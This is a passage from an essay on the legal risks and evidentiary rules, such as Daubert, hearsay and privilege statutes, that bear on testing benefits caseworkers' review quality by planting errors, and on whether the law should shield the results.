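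An expert would probably have to present the results of a seeded-error test, and a federal judge can exclude an expert whose methods are unreliable. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether anyone can test the method, how often it goes wrong, whether standards control its use, and whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it. A well-designed test should do fairly well on the first two. The other side would probably challenge the choice of errors, because a catch rate for wrong dates of birth may not apply to a misjudged disability. An expert who treats the two as equivalent risks exclusion.

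The other side would also ask who had chosen the seeded errors, because an office can raise its score by planting obvious ones and a claimant's expert can lower it by planting ones nobody could find. The two sides could agree on a set in advance, or the judge could appoint a neutral expert to choose them. But once a lawsuit has begun, the caseworkers will probably expect a test, so the best evidence would come from one the office ran before anyone sued.

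### Reasons not to test

An organisation that tests its caseworkers with seeded errors takes a legal risk. If they catch only 30% of the errors, the next claimant's lawyer can ask for the results and show them to the court. If managers saw the results and changed nothing, they will look worse than managers who never tested.

Under American rules of evidence, a poor score is easier to admit than a good one. A court will usually let a claimant use an organisation's own report against it. If the organisation offers a good report in its own favour, the court may treat it as hearsay, an out-of-court statement that the other side can't question, unless it fits an exception such as the one for routine business records.

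Not testing the review is also risky, but how risky depends on who has the burden of proof. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it had no figures to support its description of the checks. In the United States, plaintiffs usually have to prove that the review was inadequate, so an organisation with no figures may be safer.

Regulators could make tests compulsory, as aviation authorities do for baggage screeners. Independent testers could run the tests and publish only pooled results. That would reduce the temptation to plant easy errors and protect individual caseworkers, but not necessarily the organisation, because a court can order an outside tester to hand over documents. An organisation could have its lawyers commission the test and claim that the results are confidential legal advice, but it could then hardly use them to reassure the public.

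The law could also protect the results directly, but courts have been reluctant to do this on their own. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to keep a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured seaman, reasoning that companies have plenty of other incentives to carry them out. Congress has been more willing, and a 2005 law protects certain safety reports that hospitals prepare for specialist patient-safety organisations, though not patients' medical records.

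Lending law offers a closer model. Since 1996, American lenders that test themselves for discrimination, for example by sending in people who pretend to want a loan, have been able to keep the results out of lawsuits under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The protection applies only if the lender takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation it finds. It doesn't cover ordinary loan files, and a lender loses it by using the results in its own defence.

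A similar law for human review would let a benefits office withhold a poor catch rate on seeded errors only if it fixed the problem. People whose claims the office had already decided would lose useful evidence, but they would still have the approval logs and their own files. Without the protection, the office might never have run the test.
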